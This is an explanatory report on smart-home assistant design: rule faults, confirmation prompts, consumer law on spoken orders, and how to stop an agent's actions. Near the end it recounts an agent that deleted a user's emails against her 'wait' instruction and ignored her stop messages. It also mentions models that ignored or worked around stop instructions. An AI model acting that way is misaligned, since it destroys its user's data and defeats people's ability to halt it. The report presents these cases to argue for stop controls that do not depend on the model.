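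As a remedy, Huang and Cakmak suggest using "when" for events and "while" or "as long as" for states. A later study of 85 non-programmers, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, found that people tended to prefer such wording, but that "when" may be no better than "if" at helping them tell an event from a state. An interface can avoid relying on one word by stating what starts the action and what ends it: "The light goes on when the door opens and off when it closes."

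People also have trouble fixing a rule that has gone wrong. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, gave 30 people a simulated smart home with rules that were nearly right. Each person had five faults to fix, and ten of the 30 people had only an ordinary rule editor to help them. Five of those ten fully solved the easiest task, which only required changing a time, and at most two fully solved each of the other four. In 21 of their 50 sessions, people were confused about "if" and "while", and all 21 sessions ended in failure. Some people added "while the clock is 10pm" to a rule, expecting it to run at 10pm as well as at its usual times, but the rule then almost never ran.

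### Four faults in the "good night" routine

Suppose Tomas, who tends to forget the oven, adds another trigger so that "good night" also runs when both parents have left home. One evening Nora is at the cinema and Tomas is in the garden when his phone's battery dies. The software treats the missing signal as "away" and starts the routine, although Ida is upstairs. The household's rules require a veto window before a routine locks the door or turns off the oven. But the warning goes to speakers Tomas can't hear, to Nora's silenced phone and to his own dead one, so the flat battery that started the routine also prevents him from cancelling it.

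A recorded departure with no location reading from outside the house is the sign of this fault. To fix it, the software should store "unknown" as a third value beside "home" and "away", and run the routine only after a reading places each phone outside the house. If a phone doesn't confirm that it received the warning, the door should stay as it is.

Two rules can also undo each other. For her father's comfort, Nora has a rule that sets the thermostat to 20 °C when the living room drops below 19 °C. The "Good night" routine sets it to 17 °C at eleven, the room cools, and at about one in the morning Nora's rule turns the heating back up. Both rules work as written. The sign of the conflict is that the same device gets opposite commands night after night.

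Once the parents have agreed which they want, it is better to limit Nora's rule to the daytime, or to exempt the nights when her father stays, than to add a third rule that sets the thermostat to 17 again at half past one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues observed some people try a similar fix. Their blind sometimes opened at night, so they added a rule to close it at 10 p.m., but the original rule could still open it later. Two rules with the same trigger are more dangerous. McCall, Zeng and colleagues, in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, give the example of one rule that locks a door while another unlocks it, so the owner may believe the door is locked when it isn't.

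A third fault arises when one rule sets off another. Tomas has a rule, meant for weekday mornings, that sets the house to "away" when the front door locks. The "Good night" routine also locks the door, so the house switches to "away" at eleven while everyone is asleep at home. In that mode the assistant sends its warnings only to the parents' phones, so Nora's father, asleep on the sofa, no longer gets any. This fault appears in the audit trail as an action triggered by another routine instead of by a person, a clock or a sensor.

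Tomas should change the trigger to the event he had in mind, the family leaving. The executor can also prevent such accidents by not letting one routine's changes trigger another unless the owner has deliberately linked the two. That would break some useful chains until owners link them, but it would also stop loops in which two routines keep starting each other.

The last fault can occur even when the rule contains no error. Tomas chose 17 °C in January to save on heating. In June the family installs an air conditioner that uses the same thermostat, and the routine now cools the house to 17 °C every night. People repeatedly reversing a rule by hand is the usual sign that it has outlived its purpose. The fix is to give every routine an end date and to ask about existing routines whenever somebody adds a device that those routines would control.

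### Check rules against stated requirements

The conflicts above are hard to find by reading the rules, because each rule looks sensible by itself. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and a conflict may involve three rules or a person's own actions. Software can search these combinations if someone specifies which conditions must always be true.

In 2019, Zhang, He and colleagues, in *AutoTap*, built a system around such requirements. Their example is a window that should stay closed in the rain. The obvious rule, "if it begins to rain, close the window", fails if someone opens the window during a shower. In the logic that AutoTap uses, the requirement is

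G(raining → window closed)

where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "implies". AutoTap builds a graph of the states the devices can be in and the events that lead from one state to another. It then finds the steps that lead to a violation and writes rules to remove them. For the window it produces two:

- If it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window.
- If the window opens while it is raining, close the window.

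Nora's oven likewise needs two rules to satisfy "The oven should always be off while nobody is home." One turns the oven off when the last person leaves, and the other turns it off if it comes on in an empty house, perhaps because of a command from a phone. A person writing rules could easily forget the second.

AutoTap guarantees that its rules enforce the requirement in every sequence of events possible in the model. It also guarantees that the rules don't change behavior that already met the requirement, so rules for keeping the rain out can't also hold the window shut when it's sunny.

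These guarantees apply to a model of the house. If a dead phone makes the house appear empty in the model, a provably correct rule will still turn off the appliance cooking Tomas's dinner. AutoTap's rules also allow a forbidden situation to occur briefly, since no rule can stop a person from opening a window by hand. A few seconds of rain through a window do little harm, but someone may be able to walk in if the front door is unlocked for that long.

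The checker also has to see every rule. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*, reports that since September, Google Home's list of automations has omitted any routine that a third-party app marks as private. This makes the list tidier, but anyone checking it for conflicts would miss those involving a hidden routine.

The method needs correct requirements from the user. The AutoTap team asked 71 owners of smart devices to write ten requirements each and found that nearly all fitted one of seven sentence patterns, such as "[state] should always be active while [state]". In a second study, 78 people each tried to express seven of 14 household behaviors, either as rules or as requirements. For all 14 behaviors, a larger share of people succeeded with requirements than with rules. AutoTap then produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct requirements.

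A later survey of 447 people by McCall and colleagues was less encouraging. Over 90% of participants wrote a suitable requirement in some scenarios, but nobody did in others. Participants also didn't necessarily object to the rule patterns that checking tools flag as faulty. A tool should therefore describe the consequence, such as "the heating will come back on at night", and let the owner decide whether that is a problem.

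A requirement with no exceptions can also be too strict. Nora's rule about the oven would end a slow roast whenever the family went for a walk. Manufacturers could supply a few requirements that suit almost any home, such as a ban on routines that unlock the front door, and leave the rest to the owner.

### Routines that a language model writes

Google Home, like Alexa+, now lets people describe a routine instead of building it, using a Gemini tool called "Help me create". According to Android Authority's *Google Home is finally cleaning up its act* (2026), Google extended the tool's early access to more countries in March. The same update added new triggers, including oven activity, but at first only to the manual editor. A model that can't use the right trigger should tell the user, because substituting another, such as motion in the kitchen, would produce a routine that looks right but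 runs at the wrong times.

A spoken request leaves out much of what a rule needs. Suppose Tomas says, "Lock up when we've gone to bed, and turn the heating down."

| His words | What the model has to decide | A plausible wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Lock up" | Which doors | The front door and the garden shed, with his bicycle key inside |
| "When we've gone to bed" | Which event counts as going to bed | The bedroom light going off, even when Nora is still out |
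| "We" | Whether the guest counts | The parents only, while Nora's father is on the porch |
| "Turn the heating down" | How far, and until when | 17 °C, with nothing to raise it again |

Whether an owner would notice such guesses matters as much as how often the model makes them. The 2022 debugging study offers some evidence, though its rules came from a search algorithm that used the home's event history, and a language model may have only a sentence to work from. Ten people in the study used an ordinary editor, and two groups of ten reviewed repairs that the software proposed. The reviewers succeeded more often than the people with the ordinary editor, and they could pick the right repair without fully understanding it. They were confused about "if" and "while" in 43 sessions, and 26 of those still ended in a correct repair.

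People reviewing someone else's rules also misread them, in 28 of 50 sessions in one group and 18 of 50 in the other. People who wrote their own rules misread them in only one of 50 sessions. Reviewers took "office" for "outside", "above" for "below" and "open" for "close". In 10 of the 100 review sessions, they rejected every correct repair. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread statements they didn't write, which would also apply to routines written by a language model. "Lock" and "unlock" would be at least as easy to confuse when spoken aloud.

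### Try out a routine before it acts

A new routine can go through four steps before the family relies on it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

When Tomas sets up a routine, the assistant should read the rule back to him in plain words. Ordinary software should generate the sentence from the saved rule. If the language model writes it from the conversation instead, it may repeat what Tomas asked for, and the read-back will sound right even though the saved rule is wrong. The read-back should say when the action ends and give one awkward case: "Every night at 11, I'll lock the front door and set the heating to 17 degrees until 6:30. If you're in the garden at 11, you'll be locked out. Is that what you want?" The example lets Tomas picture a consequence he would otherwise have to work out himself.

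Next, the software replays last week's events and works out when the routine would have run. *Supporting end-user debugging of trigger-action rules for IoT applications* (Manca, Paternò and colleagues, 2019) found that a tool that simulates situations and detects conflicts helped people correct their rules more accurately. But people may ignore a replay they have to open and study. The debugging study offered a detailed picture of what each repair would have changed, but people consulted it in only 9 of 100 sessions, even though the researchers had explained it beforehand. The assistant should therefore report the exception without being asked: "Last week this would have locked the door seven times. On Thursday, someone was still outside."

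A replay needs the times of device events but no recordings of speech, so the home can keep a week of event times without storing conversations. A replay can't show how people would have reacted to the routine. If the door had really locked on Thursday, Tomas might have taken his key on Friday. A week also includes only one weekend, and Nora's father may not have visited then.

The third step covers more nights with a two-week trial in which the routine sends notices, such as "It's 11. I would have locked the front door now," but takes no other action. The family still has to lock the door by hand, and the notice reminds them to. If a fault has a one-in-30 chance of appearing on any night, a week's replay has about a 21% chance of including it, and the replay and trial together have about a 51% chance. Both tests will often miss rare faults, so the door and the oven should keep their veto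 windows after the trial.

The assistant shouldn't treat silence during the trial as approval. One of the tools in the debugging study inferred mistakes from people's immediate corrections, such as closing a blind that had just opened. In the two tasks where the residents were asleep or not there to notice the fault, it did not perform significantly better than the ordinary editor. A tool that had people mark the mistakes on a timeline did perform significantly better, though sessions with it averaged 11 minutes instead of five. For the "good night" routine, a short summary the next morning would let the parents point out a mistake they slept through.

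The routine starts to act only then, with an expiry date that fits its purpose. Tomas's heating setting could end on March 31. What should happen on that date depends on the action. A heating rule can lapse, because the worst result is a warm night. If the locking rule lapsed without anyone noticing, the family would go to bed believing that the door was locked. The assistant should therefore ask two weeks before that rule expires whether to renew it, and keep locking the door until someone answers.

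The question should include the routine's record, so that a parent can answer without remembering why the routine exists: "'Good night' has run 80 times since January. On 12 of those nights, somebody turned the heating back up. Do you want to keep it, change it or end it?"

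## Ask for confirmation by voice, gesture or phone

A parent has two weeks to answer a question about renewing a routine, but people have far less time to answer most of the assistant's questions. Nora is stirring a sauce when the assistant asks whether to unlock the front door. She hears one sentence and has a few seconds to reply. Whether asking her prevents a mistake depends on the form and wording of the confirmation.

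### Six forms compared

The times below are estimates. They include the reply and assume a six-word read-back or a 15-word question, spoken at 2.5 words a second.

| Form | Time | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back while acting | 2–3 seconds, with no waiting | A misheard word or wrong value, if someone is listening | Harm done before the sentence ends | Noise, an empty room, hearing loss |
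| Yes-or-no question | About 8 seconds | Stray commands, misread requests | A "yes" from habit, or one meant for somebody else | Noise, conversation, speech impairment |
| Veto window | 30–60 seconds | Wrong guesses that someone present hears about | Everything, if nobody hears the announcement | An empty house, sleep, hearing loss |
| Spoken code | About 10 seconds | Stray speech, people who don't know the code | A wrong item or amount, an overheard code | Company, noise, speech impairment |
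| Nod or hand sign | About 8 seconds | The same as a yes-or-no question | Accidental movements | Rooms without a camera or glasses, full hands, driving |
| Approval on a phone | 10 seconds with the phone in hand, otherwise minutes | Wrong names, amounts and message texts | A tap without reading | Driving, wet hands, a phone in another room |

A spoken "yes" is easy to give by accident, because the assistant listens for the answer without a wake word. If Ida asks for a cookie just after the assistant has asked whether to unlock the door, Nora's "yes" to Ida could unlock it. The assistant can avoid most such accidents by requiring words that name the action, such as "open the door". Having to name the action may also reduce approvals from habit, though nobody seems to have tested this for speech.

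Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains how to set a four-digit code to confirm purchases or prevent accidental ones. A code protects well against accidents, since a television is very unlikely to say the right four digits after an order, but Ida can learn it the first time her mother says it in the kitchen. Make Tech Easier's *How to Avoid Accidental Voice Purchasing with Amazon Alexa* also warns of this problem. A correct code doesn't show that the assistant understood the order, so Nora could say the code and still get 12 cartons of milk instead of two.

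Phone approval is usually slower, but it suits the household's most serious actions. Nora can read the full message and the recipient's name, and unlocking the phone provides the second proof of identity that those actions need. Phone approval also keeps the message private, whereas everyone at the dinner table would hear a spoken question about it.

No single way of asking for confirmation suits every situation. If someone orders groceries by voice while driving, the assistant should hold the order until they have parked instead of sending an approval request to their phone. Someone who stutters may need longer to say "yes" than the assistant normally waits, and speech recognition may misinterpret slurred speech. The assistant should give these users more time to respond and offer an alternative, such as a physical button, that it saves as their default.

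### Whether people want an assistant to ask or assume

A 2024 experiment funded by Samsung examined how an assistant that acts on its own initiative should talk to people. Six people aged 22 to 30 each spent about two and a half hours in a furnished studio apartment with a smart speaker, a television, and controllable lights and blinds. They believed they were testing an AI, but a design student in another building watched them on four cameras, typed the words for the speaker to say and could control the devices.

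The six students made 180 unprompted remarks and suggestions, about 30 per session, and never operated a device without asking first. All the residents wanted to be asked, even when the answer seemed obvious. One resident was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He liked the offer but didn't want the assistant to change the volume without his permission, because people differ in what they find loud. Nobody reported feeling annoyed, although the suggestions came every five minutes on average.

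The residents also refused or ignored suggestions that they liked. One woman left the television on when the assistant offered to switch it off, but she wanted the assistant to offer again another time. An assistant should therefore treat a refusal, or no answer, as applying only to that occasion.

The experiment is weaker evidence on the choice between asking and assuming, because the residents never experienced an assistant that assumed. They were young adults trying something new, alone, for a few hours, and a person who rarely misunderstood them chose the questions. Their preference is still a reason not to let Nora's assistant dim the lights on a guess, which her family's rules allow. But six people's views after one session can't show how carefully they would answer the hundredth question about a lamp, and programmers' attention to confirmation questions declined much sooner than that.

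### Nods, hand signs and gaze

On a headset or smart glasses, the wearer can answer without speaking. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for a headset that adds digital images to the wearer's view. The prototype predicts what help the wearer wants, offers it and accepts an answer by voice, head, hand or gaze. It selects among these to suit the situation, for instance by ignoring speech in a noisy place. A nod counts as an answer if the head changes direction three or four times within a short period. A thumbs-up must last one second, and a look at an option must last 3.5 seconds.

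Ten Google employees tried the prototype in everyday scenes, such as a gym and a bus ride, and compared it with a voice assistant they had to speak to. An exchange took 28.5 seconds on average with the prototype and 16.4 seconds with the voice assistant, because the prototype made an offer and then waited for a reply. Participants still rated the prototype less mentally demanding (21 out of 100, compared with 65) and preferred it (6.0 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale).

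Gestures may explain only part of this difference. People using the voice assistant had to think of a request and put it into words, whereas the prototype suggested one, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of gestures from the effect of suggestions. Lee and colleagues measured time, effort and preference, but not how often the headset wrongly registered a movement as an answer. None of their scenes included a task in which a mistaken "yes" would do serious harm.

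Six participants switched to head movements or voice when holding a dumbbell or cooking ingredients, so a fixed hand gesture would be a poor choice for a kitchen. Five had trouble with gaze because reading an option could also select it, and some looked away on purpose. Three wanted the headset to confirm that it had recognized their answer.

Lee and colleagues point out that someone may nod unintentionally while saying "no". The system should treat that as a refusal. A nod is enough to approve dimming the lights, but it shouldn't unlock a door, since the person may be nodding at someone else.

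### Pause where there is a real choice

A yes-or-no question can hide the decision that matters to the person. If Nora asks for the cheapest sparkling water and three flavors cost the same, "Shall I order it?" doesn't tell her that she can choose. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with blind and low-vision people who used AI agents to operate websites. Like someone using a speaker, these people can't follow the agent's work by watching a screen.

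Four people used an existing agent for a week and gave it 576 tasks that it could in principle do. The agent reported 484 of these as complete but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the other 295, the agent went ahead without asking even though the request left out a detail, such as a travel date, or matched several options. In 95% of the ambiguous cases discussed in follow-up interviews, participants hadn't realized that they had a choice.

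Before each step, the team's own agent, Morae, checks for such choices by assessing whether several options fit the request and whether the person left out an important detail. If so, it collects any information it still needs to ask a useful question, such as prices and ratings, and then pauses to let the person choose. It also uses sounds to tell the user what is happening, with different tones for a question and a completed action. A smart speaker could also use a tone to let Nora know that it is waiting for her.

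In a test of 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, Morae paused at the right step in about 66% of those that did. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step. That share would probably be higher in a home, where most requests, such as turning on a lamp, don't require the user to choose anything.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator agent and TaxyAI, the simpler agent the team built Morae on.

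| Average result | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, although it was the slowest. One suggested letting users set how often it pauses, because some are more comfortable than others with an agent that proceeds on its own.

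The agents in this study are from 2025, and newer models may recognize choices more reliably. A larger problem is that the result may not carry over to speech, because Peng and colleagues let people answer through on-screen controls, which a screen reader can repeat as often as the user likes. Nora hears a spoken list only once, so the assistant should offer her two or three options aloud and put a longer list on her phone.

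### Word the question so that a mistake is audible

Suppose Nora says, "Tell Anna we're late, and get the usual from the supermarket." The assistant answers, "You're a bit over budget. Shall I go ahead with everything?" Nora doesn't hear which Anna will get the message, what it will say or how much the food costs. A single "yes" would also approve both actions. Two questions would serve her better:

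- "Text Anna Berg, 'We're running 20 minutes late.' Send it?"
- "The groceries cost $64, which is $14 over this week's limit. Order them?"

The first version includes the recipient and the exact text, and the second includes the total and the reason the assistant is asking. Nora can now approve the message and refuse the order. As with the read-back of a new routine, ordinary software should build each question from the command that the executor will run.

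The question should also mention anything irreversible that the person may not expect. Nora may not know that a concert ticket is nonrefundable, so the assistant should tell her before she buys it. It shouldn't remind her every time that she can't unsend a text, because she already knows that and would stop listening.

Some wording needs extra care when people only hear it. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, so a question about a large order can add the digits, as in "fifty dollars, five zero". "Lock" and "unlock" differ by one short syllable, so "Open the front door to people outside?" is harder to mishear, and it includes the consequence. Negative questions such as "Don't you want me to lock it?" are a poor choice because "yes" and "no" are both ambiguous answers.

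### When silence may count as consent

An assistant can ask a question and treat silence as refusal, or offer a veto window and treat silence as consent. The better default depends on the probability *g* that the person wants the action, the benefit B if they do and the loss L if they don't. If the person doesn't respond, asking gives up an expected benefit of gB, while the veto window carries an expected loss of (1 − g)L. The veto window is better only when *g* exceeds L / (L + B), which is Horvitz's threshold for acting without asking. Silence should therefore count as consent only if the assistant would be justified in acting when it had no way to ask.

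Suppose that turning off a forgotten oven saves an average of $20 in fire risk and electricity, while turning it off by mistake ruins a $15 dinner. The threshold is then 15/35, or about 43%, so a veto window makes sense when the oven has probably been forgotten. For the front door, suppose that unlocking it when someone wants it unlocked saves $1 of trouble. With the earlier figure of $5,000 for a wrongly unlocked door, the threshold is 99.98%. The assistant will hardly ever be that sure, so it has to treat silence as a "no". The same applies to any action that could cause serious harm that nobody can undo.

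Silence after a warning is also evidence about whether to act. If nobody responds to a warning about the oven, the house is more likely to be empty, which is a further reason to turn the oven off. Silence after a warning about the lock may instead mean that Tomas is in the garden and can't hear it, which is a reason to leave the door alone.

The announcement should state the action, the time left and how to cancel: "I'm turning off the oven in one minute. Say 'keep it on' if you're still cooking." Thirty seconds for the lock and a minute for the oven are reasonable starting values, which a manufacturer should test with people in other rooms. During the countdown, the assistant should accept the cancelling phrase without the wake word, so that Nora doesn't lose the last few seconds trying to wake it.

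### Faster replies and faster payment

Manufacturers want these exchanges to be short, and users often do too. In March 2026, Google shortened the reply "Alright, I've created an alarm for 9 AM" to "Alarm set for 9 AM", according to 9to5Google's *The Gemini for Home voice assistant is now more concise, faster*. The new reply still includes the time, which is the detail most likely to be wrong. If the reply were only "Done", a user whose speaker had misheard "9 AM" as "9 PM" wouldn't find out until the alarm failed to go off in the morning.

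Android Authority reports that the same update made common commands such as "Turn on the lights" up to 40% faster, and Droid Life's *New Google Home Updates Crank Up the Speeds* (2026) describes another speed improvement in May. Running harmless commands faster doesn't reduce the user's control, but payments need more caution.

In July 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that customers could pay during a conversation with Alexa+, using a payment method saved in their Amazon account. Digital Trends reported that the feature was still a preview. Amazon's *Payments for Alexa+* explains that the customer first gives permission by scanning a QR code or responding to a notification in the Alexa app. Alexa+ then presents the account's default card.

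A customer can start a checkout by saying "Buy this", and Alexa+ uses the earlier conversation to work out what "this" means. Amazon tells shops that Alexa+ handles the voice PIN, card choice and purchase confirmation, and that they must not add their own payment screens or PIN prompts. This prevents a shop from weakening the confirmation to increase its sales. For at least 24 hours, shops must also keep the records they need to recognize a repeated payment request, so that a lost connection doesn't lead to a second charge.

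In its payment guide, Amazon promises shops less "friction" and fewer "drop-offs", meaning customers who leave before paying. This friction is mainly the trouble of opening an account on another device, and the checkout still includes a confirmation. But drop-offs are a risky measure of success for voice shopping, because a customer who hears the price, notices a mistake and cancels counts as a drop-off, just like one who gives up in annoyance. A company that tries to minimize drop-offs has a reason to remove the questions that catch mistakes.

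Amazon is also changing when people decide to buy. Shoppers can set a target price and let Alexa complete the purchase when the price drops to it, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Gives Alexa 96 Hours to Prove AI Can Sell*. This is a standing permission, so it needs a quantity limit and an end date. Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) introduces Alexa+ advertisements that people can buy from directly. The confirmation for such a purchase should mention that the suggestion was an advertisement, because Nora may otherwise think the assistant chose the product for her.

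The Alexa app has three settings for voice purchases. The account holder can require the four-digit code, let only recognized voices place orders or, as Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* explains, disable voice purchasing for everyone. None of these settings sets a spending limit.

Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* says that restricting purchases to recognized voices doesn't cover digital purchases, such as Kindle books and Prime videos, or Amazon Pay transactions. Shops can accept Amazon Pay through Alexa+, among other payment methods, so Nora and Tomas shouldn't assume that allowing only their own voices will stop Ida from buying movie tickets. They could add the voice code, or switch voice purchasing off and order on their phones.

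### The law on spoken orders

If someone orders something by mistake anyway, the law may release them from the contract. But legislators wrote most of the relevant rules with screens in mind, and it is partly unsettled how far those rules apply to speech.

Article 8 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive covers contracts that consumers make remotely by electronic means. Directly before the consumer orders, the seller must clearly present the product's main characteristics, the total price and any contract duration. The consumer must then explicitly acknowledge that ordering obliges them to pay. If ordering involves a button or "similar function", its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. The consumer isn't bound if the seller fails to obtain the acknowledgement or uses the wrong label.

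Article 8 doesn't mention voice, but the duty to obtain an acknowledgement doesn't depend on a button, so it seems to cover spoken orders. If it does, a customer who says "Buy this" and hears a chime wouldn't be bound, but one who answers "yes" to "Order this for €64, with an obligation to pay?" probably would be. The rule about labels is harder to apply to speech because it requires legible words. The EU's Court of Justice doesn't seem to have decided a case about spoken orders. Article 8 also lets sellers give only the core information through a medium with limited space or time and provide the rest elsewhere, which suits a smart speaker.

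EU consumers can usually withdraw from a distance contract within 14 days without giving a reason. From June 19, 2026, a 2023 amendment requires sellers to offer a withdrawal function for contracts concluded through an "online interface". The function must be available throughout the withdrawal period, be labeled "withdraw from contract here" or an equivalent, and let the consumer confirm the withdrawal in a second step. The EU's Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, which would include a voice assistant. But the amendment also requires the function to be prominently displayed and legibly labeled, which isn't possible on a speaker. A cautious seller would put the function in its app and on its website, and have the assistant tell customers where to find it.

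The right to withdraw doesn't cover goods that spoil quickly or leisure services for a specific date. This largely excludes fresh food and concert tickets, which people may order by voice. Confirmation before the purchase matters more for such orders.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 10 lets a person avoid the effect of a mistake they made when dealing with another party's "electronic agent", if that agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it.

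The act covers electronically stored records, so it seems to include a spoken order stored on a shop's computer. Section 10 may not help when the assistant mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", because the customer didn't make that mistake. It also matters whose agent the assistant is. Amazon says it isn't the merchant of record for Alexa+ purchases and doesn't initiate the charge, so Alexa+ could arguably be acting for the shop, the customer or Amazon. If section 10 doesn't apply, the outcome depends on the contract and other law, including the general law of mistake.

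A confirmation can also weaken the customer's legal position. If the assistant clearly names the goods and the price and Nora says "yes" without listening, the assistant has given her a chance to correct the mistake, so she probably can't rely on section 10. Sellers therefore have a legal reason to ask even if the question catches few mistakes.

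## Stop an action and undo what it has done

If a question doesn't prevent a mistake, someone has to stop the action while it is running or repair the damage afterwards. A cancel button on a phone cancels one visible task, but a spoken "stop" can refer to anything the assistant is doing. The assistant also needs time to hear and interpret the word, and some actions finish before it has done so.

### Six things "stop" can mean

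The "good night" routine has started, and the kitchen speaker is announcing that it will lock the front door in 30 seconds. Another agent on Nora's account is searching for vacation rentals. Nora calls "stop", which could mean any of the following.

| Meaning | What should end | What should continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop talking | The announcement | The routine and the search |
| Stop this action | The locking of the door | The routine's other three actions |
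| Stop the whole task | All four actions tonight | Tomorrow night's run |
| Disable the routine | Tonight's run and all later ones | Other routines and spoken requests |
| Stop listening | The microphones | Routines, sensors and agents |
| Stop every agent on the account | Everything the software is doing for Nora | Devices that people work by hand |

The assistant can often tell from the situation what "stop" refers to. If a kitchen timer is ringing and nothing else has changed in the last minute, "stop" refers to the timer. Nora's case is harder because the assistant is talking and acting at the same time.

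Horvitz's threshold also applies here. If continuing against her wishes would cost K and a needless pause would cost P, the assistant should pause when the probability that she wants the action to stop, not just the talking, exceeds P / (P + K). For a door that is about to unlock, with K at the earlier $5,000 and P at $1, a probability of 0.02% is enough. For the oven, K is smaller, but P is close to zero for a ten-second pause, so the threshold is still low.

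A bare "stop" should therefore silence the assistant and pause anything it started in the last minute or so. The assistant can then ask, "I've paused 'good night'. The front door is unlocked and the oven is on. Shall I continue?" If nobody answers, the pause should hold, because Nora can't rely on a stop that ends by itself. But this leaves the door unlocked overnight, so the assistant should send a reminder to both parents' phones.

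Commands with lasting effects need more words than "stop", such as "disable the good-night routine". If a character on television shouts "stop" and the assistant pauses the oven, the oven cools a little. If the assistant disabled the routine instead, the door could stay unlocked for weeks. A speaker that turns off its microphones after "stop listening" can't hear "start listening", so the assistant should first tell Nora how to turn them back on.

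Anyone in the house should be able to pause what is happening there without a voice match. Stopping every agent on Nora's account should require her voice or her phone, because a guest can't know what work those agents are doing.

### From the spoken word to the halt

When the assistant is talking, its software first has to separate a spoken stop command from the assistant's own voice, because the loudspeaker is much closer to the microphones than Nora is. The software has the audio it is playing, so it can subtract an estimate of that sound from the recording, a method called *echo cancellation*. Some of the sound remains, especially in a kitchen with hard walls, and may hide a short word. The assistant can therefore lower its volume as soon as anyone starts to talk.

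No one seems to have measured the whole delay for current home assistants. The table uses the speaking rate given earlier, 2.5 words a second, and the tenth of a second between comparisons in Kim and colleagues' detector, and the other values are estimates. One column is for a stop command that takes the same route as any other request, and the other is for a stop command that a small program on the speaker recognizes by itself.

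| Step | Through the language model | Recognized on the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nora notices the mistake and starts to speak | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| She says the wake word and "stop", or only "stop" | 0.8 s | 0.4 s |
| The speaker detects the word | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| The speaker waits to be sure she has finished | 0.7 s | – |
| A server turns the recording into text | 0.5 s | – |
| The model works out what to cancel | 1.0 s | – |
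| The executor cancels the command and tells the device | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 4.4 s | 1.8 s |

A bolt turns in about a second, so both stops come too late. Even with instant recognition, Nora would need more than a second to notice and speak. Only a pause before the bolt moves, such as a veto window, gives her time to stop it. An oven that takes ten minutes to heat has completed less than 1% of its warm-up after 4.4 seconds, so either stop is fast enough.

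A text message can be sent within a second, but the executor can hold each one for ten seconds first. This delay also leaves time for a second attempt to stop it. If the speaker misses Nora's first "stop" and she repeats it two seconds later, the slower route takes about 7.2 seconds in total. Kim and colleagues' detector missed 4.5% of wake words, so two misses in a row would occur about 0.2% of the time if they were independent. But the kitchen fan that drowned out the first attempt will probably drown out the second.

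Some devices also can't stop once they have started. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* documents this for a family of small laboratory motors. The stop command skips the queue of waiting commands, but a motor already moving to a fixed position still completes the move. A door lock could work the same way, so a builder has to test the stop command on each device while it is moving.

### The agent that kept deleting email

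Sending a stop command through the language model causes a delay, but a worse problem is that the command works only if the model follows it. A February 2026 case shows the risk. It involved OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to," according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it started deleting emails when she used it on her real one. She messaged it from her phone to stop, and it continued until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

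The story is based on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, but the headline of the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes only an attempt to delete them. All three report that her commands to stop had no effect.

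According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue suspects that the larger inbox triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room. The summary may have omitted the instruction to wait. That would explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored messages that had just arrived.

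OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, suggests a possible reason. Before the change, the program aborted a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of the words stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't match, and neither did "stop!". The change added phrases such as "stop don't do anything" and made the program ignore punctuation at the end of a message. The change doesn't mention Yue, so the connection to her case is a guess.

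OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists 20 English stop phrases, including "do not do that", which the earlier change had left out. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model at its next step as further guidance. A person who writes "no, not those, leave them alone" therefore still relies on the model to comply. The user can change this setting so that every new message aborts the run. The FAQ tells users to ask the agent to kill any process it has left running in the background, which again depends on the model.

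"Stop" also has two meanings in OpenClaw. The chat command "/stop" ends the current session, but a different command, typed on the computer itself, shuts down the program that connects the agent to its chat apps. AllThings.How says people often confuse the two.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. That is a fair description of trusting a test on a small inbox. But most people would tell an agent to stop in their own words, and a stop control should work when they do. Researchers have also reported tests in which some AI models ignored or worked around instructions to stop, so getting the message to the model isn't enough.

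A stop must therefore act on the executor and not depend on the model's cooperation. In the example household, it could work like this:

1. The executor marks the task as stopped and refuses any further command that belongs to it.
2. It discards the commands still waiting, including those from helper agents that the task started.
3. It sends each device that is still moving or heating the command that makes it safe.
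4. It reads the devices' status and tells Nora what has stopped and what hasn't.
5. The model then learns about the stop and can help to explain or repair the result.

Only a person should be able to remove the mark. Ordinary software should also assign each command to its task, because a model that labeled its own commands could continue the same work under a new name.

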